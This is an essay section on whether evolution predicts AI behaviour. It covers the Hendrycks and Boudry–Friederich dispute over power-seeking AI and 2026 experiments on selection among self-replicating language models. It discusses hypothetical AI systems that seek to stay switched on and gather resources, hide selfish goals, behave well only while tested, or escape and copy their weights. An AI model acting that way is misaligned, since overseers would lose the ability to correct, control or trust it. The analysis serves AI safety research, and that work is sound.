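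A commenter on Pope's essay argues that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself. The language models of the time could not keep improving their own weights like this, which the commenter saw as a major difference. If a later system could, its abilities might grow quickly for a reason unrelated to the waste in biological evolution.

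Another commenter asks whether long chains of reasoning have made AI more like evolution. Modern models may write thousands of words of working before they answer, which is a kind of inner process within the training loop. Someone replies that there are still two differences. Training can adjust the weights according to what the reasoning contains, while an animal's experiences do not change the genes it passes on. A model also starts each problem with everything it has already learned, including what it knows about human values, while a newborn brain has to start learning from scratch.

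Pope's comparison also leaves out what happens after training. When a model works something out during a conversation, that learning usually disappears with the context, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Millions of conversations a day could therefore contain a reserve of unused learning. This reserve is probably much smaller than the one human culture made available, since most conversations cover familiar ground and companies can already train new models on saved conversations. But its size depends on how people use AI, which Pope's figures for training don't measure.

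Evolution therefore gives little reason to predict a sudden jump. The human jump came once each generation could keep what earlier ones had learned, and AI systems have had that advantage from the start, because they learn from human writing and engineers can copy their weights. The human case is still a good reason to look for places where AI systems lose what they learn, so Pope goes too far when he says there is no reason to mention evolution even as an illustration.

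### Will competing AI systems seek dominance?

Evolution has led experts to opposite predictions about whether AI will try to dominate people. Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers, review the dispute in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). In 2019 Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that there is no reason to expect a hunger for power in machines, because that drive came from natural selection and natural selection does not produce AI. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it will:

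1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents.
2. AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three conditions.
3. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures that compete for resources.
4. Competition will therefore tend to produce selfish AI systems that seek dominance.

The reassuring argument is incomplete, because a machine could acquire a drive for power in another way even if people got theirs from natural selection. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek both in pursuit of a harmless one. Boudry and Friederich mention this possibility but set it aside to concentrate on Hendrycks.

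They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and dog breeding meets them just as evolution in the wild does. Puppies vary, they resemble their parents, and some leave more descendants than others. Yet many dogs are gentle and obedient, because breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

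Boudry and Friederich call present AI systems domesticated because people control their reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other systems and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers can also redesign a system all at once or borrow a feature from a rival company, so its history is less like the gradual branching of species. The selective breeding post likewise argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection.

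Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. Breeders also get unintended results, and new varieties of potato have sometimes turned out to be poisonous. For thousands of years, breeders worked without knowing about DNA, and AI developers also understand their systems poorly. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders can choose parents deliberately without understanding the mechanism of inheritance.

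Hendrycks expects market pressure to weaken human control, as companies hand more decisions to whichever AI systems outperform their rivals' systems. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became much safer despite fierce competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators investigate accidents. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

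Aviation is only a partial precedent, because everyone can see a plane crash. Darwin wrote of breeding that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and people choosing AI systems have the same problem. Customers and engineers can reject a model they see behaving badly, but not easily one that behaves well and has a dangerous goal, particularly if it understands how they choose.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system might hide its motives, but they call it circular to argue from this that selection creates selfishness, because the system would have to be selfish already. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but training might still produce the first selfish system by accident, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Selection for good behaviour would not then necessarily remove it.

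In nature, animals that win food, territory and mates leave more offspring. By the test for analogies, this is the important connection, and it holds for AI only if a system's success at taking resources determines how many copies of it exist. As long as people decide what to copy, the number of copies depends on their preferences, and evolution gives no grounds for concluding either that AI systems will have a drive for dominance or that they won't. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

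### Selection among language models

Two papers from 2026 examine when selection acts on AI models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats each trained model as an organism. Its descendants are models that inherit its weights, design or training data, and mutations are changes to any of these. If developers reuse successful models more often than others, the population has heredity, variation and selection.

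To predict how such a population will change, Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions. For example, the tasks that determine success must stay roughly the same, and a model's chance of success must not depend on which rivals it has. The population should then move towards models that preserve the distinctions those tasks require. In an experiment with small language models, selection weakly but persistently reduced the average error in this way.

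The tasks that decide which models survive can differ from those used in pretraining. Whether a mathematical argument is valid may make little difference to the next word, so pretraining may not teach models to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones well. If developers keep only models that do well on mathematics tests, selection can restore that distinction. This fits the domestication view, because people choose the tests. But Dalla Riva discusses what models can tell apart rather than what they pursue. Dalla Riva also says the assumptions suit laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

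In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied models that reproduce without anyone choosing the parents. Each genome is a short computer program. When run, it trains a small language model to output the program's own text, and that output becomes the genome of the next generation. Errors in the output are mutations. The surrounding software runs the programs and supplies computing power, but never inspects a genome.

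Blind selection can improve a language model's ability to reproduce. Hintze started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that copied itself badly. Each model received the same amount of computation and used part of it to train itself and the rest to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Most of the improvement came from two mutations, one that made the network slightly wider and one that made it learn faster.

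Evolution worked much less well when the weights were the genome. Hintze evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates on the simple task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The ancestor got half the trials right, and the surviving organisms averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations kept breaking the copying program. Another 12 populations stopped changing after mutations disabled the line of code that introduced further mutations.

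These results bear on the fear of feral AI, because a model that escapes and copies its weight file makes perfect copies, which give selection no new variation to act on. Selection could still favour some escaped models over others if they differed to begin with, but it could not build new abilities step by step. A model could also retrain each copy on slightly different data, which would combine easy copying with new variation. Hintze did not test this method.

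Teaching a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing time, even when the model is small. Hintze used a "parent" model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, to generate text and trained a "child" model on it. After two billion tokens, which took two or three days on a single graphics processor, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of standard tests. Training a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

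None of these organisms could have shown a drive for dominance. They could not read one another's files or take one another's computing budget, so selection could not favour those that tried. An experiment to test for such a drive would have to let the organisms compete directly for resources, inside a secure system.

### What trained models can show directly

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares predicting AI systems' goals from evolution to predicting a war's death toll from past wars. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which helps when estimating the toll of a future war, but once a war is under way, even poor reports from the battlefield are better evidence than past wars. The post argues that the same now applies to AI, since researchers can observe how models behave in situations that differ from their training. Language models have already contradicted one expectation drawn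 from animals, by holding intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing goals of their own.

Hintze's experiments show what happens when a selection rule differs from what its designer wants, although the organisms are far too simple to have goals like a person's. Hintze wanted organisms that made working copies of themselves, but in an early version, the rule gave those that used less computation for copying a better chance of becoming parents. A mutant appeared that barely trained its model, and by generation 17 it had taken 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the whole population was extinct a generation later.

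Traits that the selection rule ignored could also deteriorate. One line of organisms began with 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and could answer a question about each. Selection rewarded only copying that was accurate and used few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the line answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. In another line, selection rewarded only the block-catching task. The line reached a perfect score after 107 steps, while mutations doubled the resources needed to make a copy and damaged part of the code that produced variation.

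This supports the modest part of the fitness argument, that optimising for a score protects only what the score measures, and it doesn't rely on assumptions about ancient people. But the organisms changed through random copying errors, as animals do. In gradient descent, a skill that doesn't affect the score might survive, improve along with related skills or disappear, depending on which weights it shares with the skills that do. Hintze's results can't show which of these outcomes is most common in a large model.

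Researchers can run repeated experiments on which goals an AI system learns, which is impossible with human evolution because it happened only once. They can train many copies of a model on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, such as pleasing a user and telling the truth, and then test them on tasks where the goals conflict. They can also change one thing, such as the order of the training data, and repeat the run. A hundred such runs would let them estimate how often models learn the unintended goal under those conditions.

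The evolutionary argument is correct that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and this is a weakness even in this evidence. A model that recognised the test could tell the truth for as long as the test lasted. To rule that out, researchers would also have to examine the model's internal workings or test it in situations it could not distinguish from ordinary use.
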